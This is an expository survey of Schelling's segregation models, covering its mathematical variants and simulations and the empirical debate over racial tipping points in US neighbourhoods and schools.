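1. As and Bs stand in a row in random order.
2. Each person counts the four nearest people on each side and is content if at least half of them are from their own group. People near the ends have fewer neighbours but apply the same rule.
3. The discontented take turns, from left to right. Each goes to the nearest point where they would be content and squeezes in between two others. The gap they leave closes.
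4. People who have become discontented in the meantime then get their turn, and so on until nobody wants to move.

A smaller version is easy to follow by hand. *Is Segregation Robust?* (Bøg, 2007) joins the ends of the line into a ring, so the last person in each row below stands next to the first. Each person looks only at their two immediate neighbours and wants at least one to be from their own group.

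| | Ring of 10 As and 10 Bs | Discontented | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | ABABBAAABBAABBABAABB | 5 | 12 |
| First move | BAABBAAABBAABBABAABB | 2 | 10 |
| Second move | BAABBAAABBAABBBAAABB | 0 | 8 |

The first A has a B on each side, so it steps over the B to its right and joins another A. This also satisfies the A it joins and the B it stepped over, which now stands next to the B at the end of the row. One more such step settles the ring. Bøg proved that every move under this rule reduces the number of discontented people by one to four, so the process always ends. Many final arrangements are possible, from pairs of As alternating with pairs of Bs to complete separation.

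With four neighbours on each side, the blocks grow longer. Schelling's row of 70 people settled after two rounds into six blocks averaging 12 people, although blocks of five would have satisfied everybody. Thirty of the 70 had no neighbour from the other group. Other random starting orders produced between five and eight blocks.

A smaller minority ends up in larger blocks. Blocks form where enough members of a group happen to stand close together, and such places quickly become rare as the group shrinks. If a group makes up 20% of the row, the chance that at least four of eight consecutive people belong to it is 5.6%. At 10%, the chance is 0.5%. Half as many people then gather in about a tenth as many places. Schelling estimated that a 10% minority whose members want half of their neighbours to be like them would form blocks of more than 100 people in a long enough row.

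Barmpalias, Elwes and Lewis-Pye (2014) later found exact thresholds for the line in *Digital Morphogenesis via Schelling Segregation*. They studied a long ring on which discontented As and Bs swap places and each person counts *w* people on each side. When *w* is large and the minimum own-group share is below about 0.353, the random starting pattern hardly changes. Between 0.353 and one half, the ring settles into blocks whose typical length grows exponentially with *w*. Above one half, the groups separate completely.

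The figure of 0.353 comes from comparing how likely two rare features are in a random ring. One is a discontented person, who can start a chain of moves. The other is a stretch of about *w* people that stops a chain because it contains so many of one group that those members will stay whatever happens outside, since each of them counts the whole stretch. If *m* is the minimum share and *D*(*p*) = ln 2 + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*), the chance of a discontented person falls roughly as exp(−2*wD*(*m*)) and the chance of such a stretch as exp(−*wD*(2*m*)).

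| Minimum share | 2*D*(*m*), for discontented people | *D*(2*m*), for stretches that hold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.165 | 0.020 |
| 0.353 | about 0.088 | about 0.088 |
| 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.193 |

A larger number means the feature is rarer. At 0.30, there are many stable stretches for each discontented person, so each disturbance dies out close to where it began. At 0.40, discontented people far outnumber the stretches that could stop them, so one group can take over a long part of the ring before anything halts it.

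Requiring a larger share of like neighbours can produce less separation. At a minimum of exactly one half, block length grows only as a power of *w*, so with large neighbourhoods the blocks are shorter than at 0.40. At one half, so many people are discontented that many chains start close together and soon meet.

### The checkerboard

Schelling's second model includes empty homes because people can't move in between two existing houses. He scattered 138 people at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, leaving about a third of the squares empty. A person's neighbours are the people on the eight surrounding squares. Anyone with fewer than half of their neighbours from their own group moves to the nearest empty square that satisfies them.

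At the start, 43 people were discontented. On average, about half of a person's neighbours were from their own group, and one person in ten had no neighbour from the other group. When the moves stopped, the average share of neighbours from a person's own group was about four fifths, and 40% of people had no neighbour from the other group. Starting the moves from a corner of the board instead of the centre raised that 40% to two thirds. The order of moves changed the details but not the general result.

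Like neighbours outnumbered unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1 when people asked for a minimum share of about a third, but by at least 4 to 1 when they asked for half. Schelling gives three reasons for the steep rise. Higher demands make more people discontented at the start. They also lead each mover to a place with more of their own group, where the mover adds a like neighbour for each of those people. And they cause each move to upset more people who had been content.

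It is hard to tell from the final pattern which group wanted it. In one run the As wanted nearly twice as large a share of like neighbours as the Bs did, but they ended up with 2.5 like neighbours for each unlike one, against 2 for the Bs. When an A and a B live next door, each has an unlike neighbour, so one group can't withdraw without separating the other. The groups' average ratios can differ only if one group lives more densely. In this run, 17% of the squares in the As' areas were empty, compared with 37% in the Bs' areas.

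Schelling also let people refuse places with too many of their own group. The board took many more moves to settle, and minority members often spread out in lines, where more of the majority could live near them. Some areas emptied in the middle because people wanted to live near the boundary with the other group.

### When everybody prefers an even mix

The two-block example in the previous section ended in separation even though everybody preferred an even mix. Zhang (2004), in *Residential segregation in an all-integrationist world*, proved that the same happens in a city where people count only nearby homes. Zhang (2011), in *Tipping and Residential Segregation*, added an account of how the mix breaks down.

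This model has no empty homes. Everybody likes a half-and-half neighbourhood best, but would rather have only neighbours of their own group than only neighbours of the other. At each step, two randomly chosen people consider swapping homes. They usually swap if it raises their combined payoff, because the one who gains more can compensate the other. Occasionally they swap by mistake.

The table compares what the same house is worth to an A and to a B, which shows why the two groups separate. It uses the payoffs from the 2011 simulations, with eight neighbours.

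| As among the eight neighbours | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth to an A | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Worth to a B | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

An A and a B both most prefer a house with four As around it, and they value it equally. With five As nearby, the house is worth more to an A than to a B, and the difference grows by 0.15 with each additional A. Trade therefore tends to give each house to the group that already has the majority around it.

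This difference depends only on how much better it is to have all like neighbours than none, not on how much people like an even mix. If the best mix were worth 10 points instead of 1, the house with five As around it would be worth 7.65 to an A and 7.50 to a B, which is still a difference of 0.15.

Zhang turned this into a potential function. Every swap that raises the pair's combined payoff reduces the number of unlike pairs, meaning neighbouring homes with an A in one and a B in the other. For example, if an A with three like neighbours swaps with a B who also has three, each ends up with five. Their combined payoff rises from 1.5 to 1.8, and the city has four fewer unlike pairs. When mistakes are rare, the city therefore spends almost all its time in the patterns with the fewest unlike pairs, in which the groups live apart. At the error rate in the 2011 simulations, each additional unlike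 pair makes a pattern about half as likely in the long run.

Zhang started one simulation of 900 homes from a perfect checkerboard, in which everybody had their favourite mix. The checkerboard broke down at once. An A and a B who swap homes there still have four like neighbours each, so they are no worse off, but their old and new neighbours are left with three or five. Some of those people can then gain by swapping, and each such swap upsets the mix for others.

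Another simulation began with stripes two homes wide. No two people could raise their joint payoff by swapping homes, so the stripes lasted until several mistakes had accumulated. The number of unlike neighbouring pairs rose from 1,260 to about 1,359, then fell until the groups had separated, and did not recover. Most people in a separated city have no half-and-half home to move to and can choose only between having all like neighbours and having none.

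The proof depends on people counting only a small part of the city. If everybody counted the whole city, no swap would change anybody's mix, and all patterns would be equally likely. The assumption about compensation also matters, but an ordinary housing market has a similar effect when a house goes to the highest bidder.

### What drives separation on a grid and on a ring

*Schelling's Spatial Proximity Model of Segregation Revisited* (Pancs and Vriend, 2003) compares several preferences to find out which feature matters for segregation. On its grids, each group occupied 40% of the homes and the rest were empty. One randomly chosen person at a time moved to the best home available. Pancs and Vriend measured separation by counting clusters, which are connected areas that contain only one group. Fewer clusters mean more separation.

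| Preference | Clusters on a 5 × 5 grid | Clusters on a 100 × 100 grid |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 7.8 | just over 2,000 |
| Equally content with any mix unless outnumbered | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| Even mix best, but nothing if outnumbered | 2.0 | 12 |
| Even mix best, large majority and small minority equally bad | 5.0 | about 1,700 |

The first two preferences led to nearly complete separation, even though people with the second disliked living only among their own group. The third kept the large grid mostly mixed. So on a grid, the groups separate because people prefer being in a large majority to being in a small minority. Zhang's formula implies the same, because if having all like neighbours were no better than having none, a swap would never change the combined payoff and every pattern would be equally likely.

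On the ring, by contrast, with ten As, ten Bs and four neighbours on each side, the groups separated in all 1,000 runs under every preference, including the symmetric one. At the end only four people had their favourite mix. In 18 arrangements all 20 would have had it, but the moves did not lead to any of them. A place on the border between two long blocks always offers an even mix, because a newcomer can squeeze in and push the people already there further from the border. As people keep moving to these borders, the short blocks disappear.

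Pancs and Vriend then tested a ring of 25 homes, five of them empty, where people could move only into an empty home. The symmetric preference no longer led to separation, so the earlier difference between the ring and the grid comes from the rule for moving and has little to do with the number of dimensions. The earlier ring results suit a queue or a row of people standing in a room, while houses on a street are closer to the grid.

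Separation on a large ring can take a long time when people prefer a mix. With 100 people in each group, the ring separated completely within 25,000 turns if people disliked only being outnumbered. If they liked an even mix best, six blocks remained after 50 million turns. During that run, the number of blocks once jumped from 12 back up to 75. When a block shrinks to four people, a member of the other group can move into its middle to get an even mix, and many others soon follow.

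### Restoring the mix

In Bøg's version, people live on a ring and look at the person on either side. They most like having one neighbour from each group, then two from their own group, then two from the other. If people sometimes make mistakes, the groups again separate in the long run. But if a single resident would rather have two neighbours from the other group than two from their own, the ring always ends up evenly mixed, even without mistakes.

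The likely reason is that this person is willing to go first. An A of this kind who has only As nearby will move into the middle of a block of Bs. Another A can then settle beside them and have one neighbour from each group, which no A could do there before. If the unusual resident is later surrounded by As, they can move and do the same elsewhere. Once everybody has one neighbour from each group, nobody wants to leave.

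This result is also fragile, because it relies on a ring where people can move in between any two residents and on every other resident liking an even mix best. Bøg found that such a person makes no difference if the others only want at least one neighbour from their own group.

Bøg also doubted that long-run separation arrives soon enough to matter. In simulations with mistakes, the wait for complete separation rose rapidly with the number of residents. If one of two blocks of As must dissolve into the other, the next person to move is less likely to come from the shrinking block as it gets smaller.

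Whether a stable arrangement exists can also depend on which mix people like best. In *Tolerance is Necessary for Stability*, Bilò and colleagues (2022) studied people on a network who swap places only if both gain, and whose payoff falls as their own group's share of neighbours moves away from a favourite level in either direction. On networks where everybody has about the same number of neighbours, an equilibrium, in which no two people would both gain by swapping, always exists if the favourite share is one half or less. If people prefer to be in a moderate majority, there may be no equilibrium, and swapping can go on forever. The surveys of white Americans suggest a favourite share above one half.

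### Smooth or step-shaped preferences

The people on Schelling's checkerboard have a sharp limit, and researchers disputed in the *American Journal of Sociology* whether this matters. Bruch and Mare reported in 2006 that their simulated cities became highly segregated only if people had such a limit. When people made finer distinctions between mixes, their preferences alone did not segregate the city. Since people's survey answers seemed to change gradually with the mix, Bruch and Mare concluded that racial preferences might not be enough to explain the segregation of American cities.

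Van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy (2009) replied in *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* that smooth preferences can separate people just as thoroughly, and that the result depends on how much chance affects people's choices.

The model of two equal groups and two options shows how this can happen. Suppose having only neighbours from one's own group is worth *c* points more than having none. The step-shaped rule gives the whole gain when the share of own-group neighbours reaches one half, while the smooth rule increases it evenly as the share rises from 0% to 100%. People choose by the usual formula, in which a larger β means chance matters less. The table shows how each group ends up divided between the two options.

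| β × *c* | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step at one half | 73:27 | 88:12 | 95:5 | 98:2 |
| Smooth | 50:50 | 50:50 | 93:7 | 98:2 |

The shape of people's preferences matters most when chance plays a large part in their choices. In that case, only a step-shaped preference separates the groups, as Bruch and Mare found. The shape hardly matters when chance plays a small part, as their critics argued. A forecaster therefore needs to know how strongly people respond to the mix compared with everything else that affects their choice.

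A step can also prevent separation. Boke and colleagues simulated 54 variants of the checkerboard that differed in how people search, when they accept a new home and whether two people can share one. Most of these cities had 101 × 101 homes, and people counted everyone within ten homes of their own. In 14 variants, the city changed once from mixed to separated as the minimum share rose, usually at a share between 35% and 50%. In 20, it separated and then became mixed again at higher minimum shares. Ten never separated, and in the other ten, the result depended on how far people searched.

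Mixing returns because people who want a large majority can't find one. If half of the homes are empty, a person in this city has about 160 neighbours, and the own-group share around a randomly chosen home has a standard deviation of about four percentage points. Of the roughly 5,100 empty homes, about 30 have neighbours who are at least 60% As, and the expected number with at least 70% is about 0.001. People who accept nothing below 70% therefore stay where they are, discontented, in a mixed city.

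Boke and colleagues then replaced the step with a payoff that rises steadily up to the minimum share. People would now move from a home at 50% to one at 55%, and each such move made the new area more attractive to others in their group. The city separated at all high minimum shares, so the smooth preference led to more separation than the step. Most residents of the mixed city under the step rule want to leave, so the mix is not a sign of tolerance.

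How people searched for a home had a smaller effect. Separation began at a minimum share of about 45% when people took the nearest suitable home, and at about 35% when they searched the whole city at random, because each mover could then upset a neighbourhood anywhere. With only eight neighbours, as on the original checkerboard, it began at about 30%.

### How abrupt the change is

Water boiling and a magnet losing its magnetism are both phase transitions. At some phase transitions, called critical points, disturbances in the material extend over all distances. If a city had a critical point, one family's move could affect homes arbitrarily far away, and simulations of small cities would be a poor guide to large ones. Physicists had reported signs of a critical point on grids of up to 60 × 60 homes.

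In *Absence of critical scaling in the Schelling segregation model*, Rifaki (2026) found no critical point. The study used more than 12,500 simulations on grids from 20 × 20 to 320 × 320, with 90% of the homes occupied and discontented people moving to random empty ones. With eight neighbours, the change from mixed to separated came at a minimum share between 27.1% and 27.8%, whatever the size of the grid. The variation between runs shrank in proportion to the number of homes, as it would if the city were made of many independent areas. Homes typically resembled each other over a distance of only three to six homes. A modest grid is therefore enough to predict the local pattern in a closed city.

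The change is still sharp, largely because people with at most eight neighbours can have only 23 different own-group shares. Nobody can have a share between 1/4 and 2/7, so a simulated city where people insist on 26% goes through exactly the same moves as one where they insist on 28%, given the same start and random draws. The result jumps when the minimum share passes one of the 23 values. When it passes 1/4, for example, somebody with eight neighbours needs three from their own group instead of two, and the percentage of people who are discontented at the start rises from 6% to 11%.

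Rifaki also calculated how many further departures each one causes. When an A leaves, some of the As around it become discontented. Near the point of change, one departure leads directly to about 0.3 to 0.4 others, so a chain has 1.4 to 1.6 departures on average. In tests that forced one content person to move, the average chain length was within 15% of the calculated value for minimum shares up to about a third. Most chains stopped immediately, and most of the rearrangement came from a few long ones. The city separates because many residents are discontented at the start, and no single chain has to cross it.

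On a 40 × 40 grid, the minimum share at which the city separated rose towards one half as neighbourhoods grew, from about 25% with eight neighbours to 35% with 80 and 40% with 168. When Rifaki gave people widely varying minimum shares, the city separated at a lower average, because the most demanding residents started the moves. Xie and Zhou had found less separation when tolerances varied, so the effect seems to depend on whose tolerances vary and how people move.

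### A city that people can enter and leave

The number of As and Bs is fixed in all these models. van Dissel, Pham and Merbis (2026), in *Symmetric preferences, asymmetric outcomes*, let people move into and out of the city, so that one group can grow at the other's expense. Their model has no limits or payoffs, only rates at which things happen:

- People of either group move into an empty home at the same basic rate and leave at another basic rate.
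- Each A next door makes it more likely that an A will fill an empty home and that a B will leave. This in-group effect has strength *r*, and it works the same way for Bs.
- Each A next door also attracts Bs and drives out As, with strength *s*. This out-group effect is again the same for both groups.

If *r* is larger than *s*, members of the same group cluster together, but the two groups remain equally numerous as long as *r* is moderate. Above a critical value of *r*, one group takes over most of the city. Which group does so is random, because the rules treat both alike. If As become slightly more numerous, more empty homes and more Bs have As next door, so As arrive faster and Bs leave faster.

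A calculation that ignores clustering puts the critical value at

*r* = 1/4 + 3*s* + *T*/8

where *T* is the basic rate of leaving divided by the basic rate of arriving. For *s* = 0.5 and *T* = 1, this gives 1.875. In simulations, the change came at about 3.80, roughly twice as high. Averages over the whole city mislead here because As live mostly near As and Bs near Bs, which reduces the contact between the groups. Far above the critical value, the calculation works better. At *r* = 5, it predicts that one group will occupy 86% of the homes and the other 2%, with the rest empty. Below the critical value, each group has a third.

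This critical value is a tipping point in that it is the strongest preference at which the balanced state is stable. Van Dissel and colleagues found that the distance over which homes affect each other grows without limit at this value, unlike at the change in Rifaki's closed city. A forecaster studying one district that people can freely enter and leave should therefore consider that an even balance may give way to dominance by either group. The model has not yet been tested on real data, but van Dissel and colleagues chose to use rates of moving partly because population registers record them.

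### People playing the model

Laboratory experiments replace the simulated residents with people who earn points according to who their neighbours are. Benito and colleagues (2011), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Schelling Models*, had participants play the line model, choosing positions either one after another or all at once. The groups separated in both versions. When everybody chose at once, the positions people happened to take in the first round showed the others where to gather, and separation came faster if moving was costly.

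Such experiments confirm that people can find the separated equilibrium when the points reward it. These experiments provide little evidence about whether people have such preferences, because the experimenter sets them.

Tsvetkova and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms*, tested the prediction that groups separate even if people prefer a mix. High-school students played four real-time games with different rewards. The groups separated when players earned points for having similar neighbours, but stayed mixed when players earned points for having different neighbours or a diverse neighbourhood, contrary to what earlier simulations had suggested.

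The students kept moving while their scores were below the maximum, but they often did not pick the best position available. Zhang's proof requires mistakes to be rare, so the students' frequent mistakes may have helped keep the groups mixed. The rewards may also matter, because if points depend only on diversity, being in a large majority is no better than being in a small minority. Pancs and Vriend's large grid also stayed mostly mixed under that preference. A closer test of Zhang's result would give the most points for an even mix, and more points for having all like neighbours than for having none.

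## Looking for tipping points in real neighbourhoods, schools and jobs

Researchers can calculate a model neighbourhood's tipping point from its tolerance schedule, but for a real neighbourhood they have to infer it from changes in the mix between censuses ten years apart. Most have used American census tracts, areas of about 4,000 people.

### Bidding for the same homes

Schelling's model has no housing prices. Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation*, added them by letting white and minority households bid for the same homes, with each home going to the highest bidder. They count everyone who is non-white or Hispanic as "minority", even where these residents outnumber white ones.

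To illustrate their model, suppose a neighbourhood has 100 identical homes. If all its residents were white, the *n*th keenest white household would pay a monthly rent of $2,000 − $10*n*. If a fraction *m* of the homes had minority residents, every white household would offer $2,500 × *m*² less. The *n*th keenest minority household would pay $1,200 − $5*n*, whatever the mix.

| Minority households | Lowest offer among white residents | Lowest offer among minority residents | Who wins the next home |
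|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1,075 | $1,150 | a minority household |
| 20 | $1,100 | $1,100 | neither |
| 30 | $1,075 | $1,050 | a white household |
| 40 | $1,000 | $1,000 | neither |
| 50 | $875 | $950 | a minority household |

The mix with 20 minority households is stable, because bidding pushes the number back to 20 from either side. The mix with 40 is unstable, because with a few more minority households the neighbourhood loses all its white residents.

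If the city's minority population grows, more minority households want these homes and their offers rise. When the highest offer rises from $1,200 to $1,225, the two mixed equilibria merge at 30 minority households. Above $1,225, there is no mixed equilibrium. Card and colleagues call this 30% the tipping point, meaning the highest minority share at which a stable mixed equilibrium exists. It depends on how strongly white households react to the mix. If their offers fell by $2,000 × *m*² instead, the tipping point would be 37.5%.

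In this model, rents don't jump when a neighbourhood passes the tipping point, because the first homes to change hands do so at nearly the old rent. House prices might jump, since buyers also care about what the neighbourhood will be like in ten years. Dorn (2008) argues in *Price and Prejudice* that a key limitation of Schelling's model is that it ignores prices and expectations. In Dorn's model, renters and owners affect each other through both.

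### Why attachment to a place steadies a mix

The stable mix in the example exists only because white households differ in how much they want to live in this particular neighbourhood. Some may work round the corner or belong to a church there. When a few white households leave, the ones who stay are those who want to live there more, so they are harder to outbid.

Without these differences, the stable mix disappears. Suppose the neighbourhood is similar to many others, so every white household offers $1,200 − $2,500 × *m*² and every minority household offers $1,100. The offers are equal at a minority share of 20%. At 21%, white households offer $1,090 and lose the next home, while at 19% they offer $1,110 and win it. The 20% mix is now a tipping point in the other sense, an unstable equilibrium between an all-white and an all-minority neighbourhood.

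Card, Mas and Rothstein (2008), in *Are Mixed Neighborhoods Always Unstable?*, describe this contrast and suggest that suburbs, which are easier to substitute for one another, may have fewer devoted residents than inner-city districts. This fits the two-option model, in which the proportional outcome is stable when tastes differ widely.

### Searching for a break

If neighbourhoods tip, a graph of white population change against the starting minority share should drop sharply somewhere. Card and colleagues looked for such a drop in each large US metropolitan area for each decade from the 1970s to the 1990s. For each census tract, they calculated the ten-year change in the number of white residents as a percentage of the tract's total starting population. A tract of 4,000 people that goes from 3,600 white residents to 3,200 has a change of −10%.

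Since nobody knows in advance where the drop is, they located it in two ways.

- **Best-fitting break.** They tried every possible threshold up to a minority share of 50%. For each one, they predicted that all tracts below it would have one average change and all tracts above it another. They kept the threshold that predicted the changes best.
- **City average.** They fitted a smooth curve to the tracts of a metropolitan area and found the minority share at which the white population grew exactly as fast as in the area as a whole. Tracts with smaller minority shares typically grew faster than that, and tracts with larger ones more slowly.

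Both methods will produce a threshold in nearly any city, including one where nothing tips. Suppose white population change varies at random across 300 tracts. A researcher who tries fifty thresholds and keeps the best will still find a gap between the tracts on either side of it, because some thresholds will separate higher values from lower ones by chance. Testing the gap on the same tracts would make it look real.

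Card and colleagues avoided this by searching for the threshold in a random two thirds of the tracts in each area and measuring the drop in the remaining third. A drop that appeared by chance in the first group would average zero in the second. The table gives their results for thresholds found by the city-average method. The last three rows compare tracts just above the threshold with tracts just below it, in percentage points of the starting population.

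| | 1970–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan areas | 104 | 113 | 114 |
| Average threshold (minority share) | 11.9% | 13.5% | 14.5% |
| Gap in white population change | −12.1 | −13.6 | −7.3 |
| Gap in minority population change | +2.0 | −1.1 | +2.9 |
| Gap in total population change | −10.1 | −14.7 | −4.3 |

The gaps in white population change are between four and seven times their standard errors, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. Thresholds varied between cities, mostly from 5% to 20%. In Chicago in the 1970s, the threshold was 5.7% and the gap was about 30 points. Some cities had no threshold, such as Pittsburgh in the 1980s, where the curve is smooth with no break.

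The fourth row of the table is odd because, if minority households were outbidding white ones for a fixed number of homes, every missing white resident would have a minority replacement. That happened in the 1990s in tracts that were already almost fully built up, which had 4.7 points fewer white residents and 4.7 points more minority residents above the threshold. Where there was still open land, the main difference was slower growth because builders stopped building, rather than an exodus.

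Rents hardly reacted, as the model predicts. The estimated breaks in rent growth were between −0.6% and −1.5%, and none was distinguishable from zero. The breaks in house values were at most 3.6%.

Card and colleagues also tested whether thresholds are higher where white people are more tolerant. They scored the white residents of 81 metropolitan areas by their answers to four survey questions, such as whether the law should ban marriages between Black and white people and whether homeowners should be free to refuse Black buyers. Memphis had the least tolerant score and San Diego the most tolerant. The gap between their scores corresponds to a threshold about 7.5 percentage points higher in San Diego, other things being equal, which is large next to the average threshold of 13%. The estimate held up after Card and colleagues allowed for incomes, crime and the riots of the 1960s, though tolerant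 cities could differ from intolerant ones in unmeasured ways.

### One-sided and two-sided tipping

A drop in white population growth at a 13% minority share fits both senses of "tipping point". If 13% is an unstable equilibrium, neighbourhoods just above it should lose their white residents and those just below it should lose their minority residents. If 13% is the last stable mix, only the neighbourhoods above it should change quickly. Card and colleagues call these two-sided and one-sided tipping. They compare the first to a marble on top of a ridge and the second to a marble on a plateau with one steep edge.

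Planners who want mixed neighbourhoods have to keep intervening for ever if any small change can tip the mix, but if a range of mixes is stable, they only have to keep each neighbourhood away from the edge of that range.

In the second paper, Card and colleagues tested this directly by following all tracts within three percentage points of their city's 1970 threshold until 2000. They found no sign of minority residents leaving the tracts just below it. In every later census, at most a fifth of the tracts on either side had lost minority residents, and practically none had lost half of them. The number of minority residents had at least doubled in about half of the tracts by 1980 and in about four fifths by 2000. Tracts just below the threshold attracted minority residents faster than those just above it.

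A minority share of 5% can't fall by much, so Card and colleagues repeated the comparison in cities with thresholds above 10%. Even there, only about one tract in ten that started just below the threshold had lost more than five points of minority share by 1980.

So the two-sided version fails, at least for these cities and decades. The evidence that mixes below the threshold persist is weaker. Of the tracts just below their threshold in 1970, 60% had crossed it by 1980. Card and colleagues explain this with the plateau, since a small shock can tip a tract that is close to the edge. Some of these tracts may not have been tipping, because thresholds rose a little during the decade. Still, a tract two points below the threshold in 1970 was more likely than not to cross it.

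Tracts above the threshold often changed slowly. In the median tract just above it, the minority share was about the same in 1980 as in 1970, though in a quarter of these tracts it had risen by ten percentage points or more. Change that takes decades is more consistent with people moving for ordinary reasons than with panic.

Card and colleagues also estimated thresholds for three cities in earlier years. In Chicago and Detroit they were near zero in 1940 and 1950. In Cleveland the threshold fell from near 10% in 1940 to near zero in 1950. All three thresholds had risen substantially by 1970. In 1950 these cities had many all-white tracts, a few that were almost entirely Black, and practically none in between.

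### A test that finds no tipping point

Easterly used the same census data and came to the opposite conclusion. The disagreement is mostly about what counts as tipping.

Easterly's test follows from a simple version of Schelling's model. Let *F*(*w*) be the fraction of white people who would accept a neighbourhood that is *w* white. The white share should then change by *F*(*w*) − *w*. For classic tipping, this change must be negative below some high white share and positive above it, so that mostly white neighbourhoods become whiter. Easterly fitted a fourth-order polynomial to about 41,000 tracts from 1970 to 2000, which let the relationship between the starting share and its change take a wide range of smooth shapes.

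The predicted change in white share was negative for every mostly white tract, and the whitest tracts lost more white share than the mixed ones. When Easterly let each of 202 metropolitan areas have its own constant, only the area around Johnson City, Tennessee, had an intermediate tipping point. Population density was the best predictor of change, with densely populated areas losing white share and sparsely populated ones keeping it. Easterly concludes that the main cause was probably white residents moving from central cities and inner suburbs to the outer suburbs.

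Taken literally, Easterly's curve also implies that 18% of white people would leave as soon as a single non-white resident arrived, and that 8% would never leave whatever the mix. Easterly doubts this reading. The non-white population of metropolitan areas nearly tripled in those thirty years, while the white population grew by only 15%, so the average neighbourhood had to become less white even if nobody cared about the mix.

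Easterly tested the two-sided prediction that the whitest neighbourhoods become whiter. The prediction failed, which agrees with the finding that minority residents did not leave tracts below the threshold. This is weaker evidence against one-sided tipping, which doesn't require any neighbourhood to become whiter. Easterly's method would also blur one-sided tipping, because it fits one curve across cities. If one city tips at a minority share of 5% and another at 20%, the curve slopes gently where each city has a sharp drop. A separate constant for each city doesn't fix this. It moves the curve up or down, but the drops are at different points along the horizontal axis.

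Easterly fairly replies that a local break is necessary for the classic story but not enough to establish it. In his example, a third of a city's white people want at least 30% white neighbours, a third want at least 60% and a third want at least 90%. The city has three tipping points, but each leads only to the next stable mix, and everybody ends up close to what they wanted.

Between 1970 and 2000, the white share fell by at least 50 percentage points in about one tract in ten, and 14% of tracts went from a white majority to a non-white one.

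### Change at the edge

Tests of single tracts leave out neighbouring tracts, but a household near a tract's boundary probably cares about the houses across the road. Card and colleagues did check whether tipping just reflected an expanding Black or Hispanic district, and concluded that it didn't, since the breaks they found were largest far from such districts.

Davis, Easton and Thies dispute this in *Segregation, Spillovers, and the Locus of Racial Change* (2025). They labelled each tract by its largest group, joined neighbouring tracts with the same label into clusters, and measured each tract's distance, in tracts, from the edge of a minority cluster. In the 1970s, the white share fell by more than 25 percentage points in 3,845 of 35,725 tracts. More than half of these lay on a boundary between clusters, and about four fifths either lay on one or were connected to one by an unbroken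 chain of tracts that also lost more than 25 points.

Schelling's checkerboard would produce changes that line up along an edge, because people there respond to homes on all sides. A model in which people care only about their own tract does not explain this pattern.

Davis and colleagues say that the building of suburbs explains why the breaks were largest far from the edge, even if the changes happened at the edge. In a made-up example, two suburban tracts each start with 1,000 people. One is 98% white and has empty fields, and it grows to 3,000 people who are still 98% white. The other is 92% white and doesn't grow. The first gains 1,960 white residents, or 196% of its starting population, and the second gains none. Neither tract's white share has changed and no white family has left, but the measure used by Card and colleagues differs by 196 percentage points between them.

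In Chicago, for example, white population change in the 1970s ranged from almost −100% to more than +300% among tracts below the 5.7% threshold. The fast-growing tracts were nearly all thinly populated suburbs. Davis and colleagues therefore split the tracts into three kinds and measured the break at the threshold separately in each. They classed tracts as urban if they had at least 1,000 people per square kilometre, and as "near" if they were within about two tracts of the edge of a minority cluster.

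| | 1970–80 | 1980–90 | 1990–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in white population change: all tracts | −12.1 | −13.6 | −7.3 |
| Urban, near | −6.8 | −2.3 | −5.4 |
| Urban, further away | −1.8 | −0.8 | −3.9 |
| Suburban | −13.8 | −19.6 | −3.3 |
| Gap in change of white share: urban, near | −7.1 | −2.5 | −4.8 |
| Urban, further away | +0.8 | −1.5 | −2.1 |
| Suburban | −0.7 | −0.9 | −1.6 |

In the suburbs, the gap in white numbers is large in the first two decades, but the gap in white share is close to zero. White families moving out of the city avoided places that already had some minority residents, which reflects a racial preference but is not an exodus. There is little tipping in urban tracts far from the edge, which should behave most like Schelling's single place. Near the edge, the gap averages about five points, less than half of what Card and colleagues reported for all tracts together.

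In an earlier draft, Davis, Easton and Thies (2024) went further, replacing the curve fitted to all tracts with one fitted only close to the threshold and leaving out tracts whose population grew by more than 60%. All the originally significant breaks then shrank to about zero, with small margins of error. In the 2025 version, they keep the original method for comparison and acknowledge that looking strictly for a jump may be too demanding a test, since a steep slope would also fit the theory.

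The correction seems right about the suburbs, but it may go too far near the edge. Davis and colleagues kept one threshold for each metropolitan area, estimated from all its tracts together. If Chicago's 5.7% mostly marks the difference between growing suburbs and the old city, it is probably the wrong place to look for a break in urban tracts, and measuring there would make the break look smaller than it is. A quarter of the urban tracts near an edge lost 25 points or more of white share in the 1970s, against 4% of suburban ones. That is a drastic change, even if it didn't start at the same mix in each tract.

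### Schools

A school has a clear boundary, a known enrolment and a new intake each year, so it is closer to the single place in Schelling's model than a census tract is. Card and colleagues repeated their search on elementary schools in 72 metropolitan areas in the 1990s. White enrolment growth was 7.4 percentage points lower just above the threshold, almost the same gap as in neighbourhoods in that decade. Minority pupils replaced few of the missing white pupils, so the schools grew more slowly. The suburban objection applies to schools too, because those in new suburbs add pupils quickly.

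Caetano and Maheshri (2017), in *School segregation and the identification of tipping behavior*, used a method that lets the tipping point differ between schools in the same city. They estimated how much white and minority parents in Los Angeles cared about a school's racial mix, then simulated what would happen to each school if its mix were different. Between 1995 and 2012, schools differed greatly in whether they had a tipping point and where it was. Many were still moving towards an equilibrium in 2012.

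Estimates of tipping points vary with the method and the years studied. An early draft of *School Segregation and the Identification of Tipping Points* (Caetano and Maheshri, 2011), covering 2001 to 2006, found a tipping point in 53% of Los Angeles schools, at minority shares from 25% to 75%. Nearly every school could settle as a segregated minority school, and more than half could also settle as a segregated white school. Caetano and Maheshri (2012), covering 2002 to 2006, found tipping points in over 60% of schools, at minority shares as low as 15%. Tipping points differ so much between schools that a single threshold for Los Angeles would be wrong for most of them.

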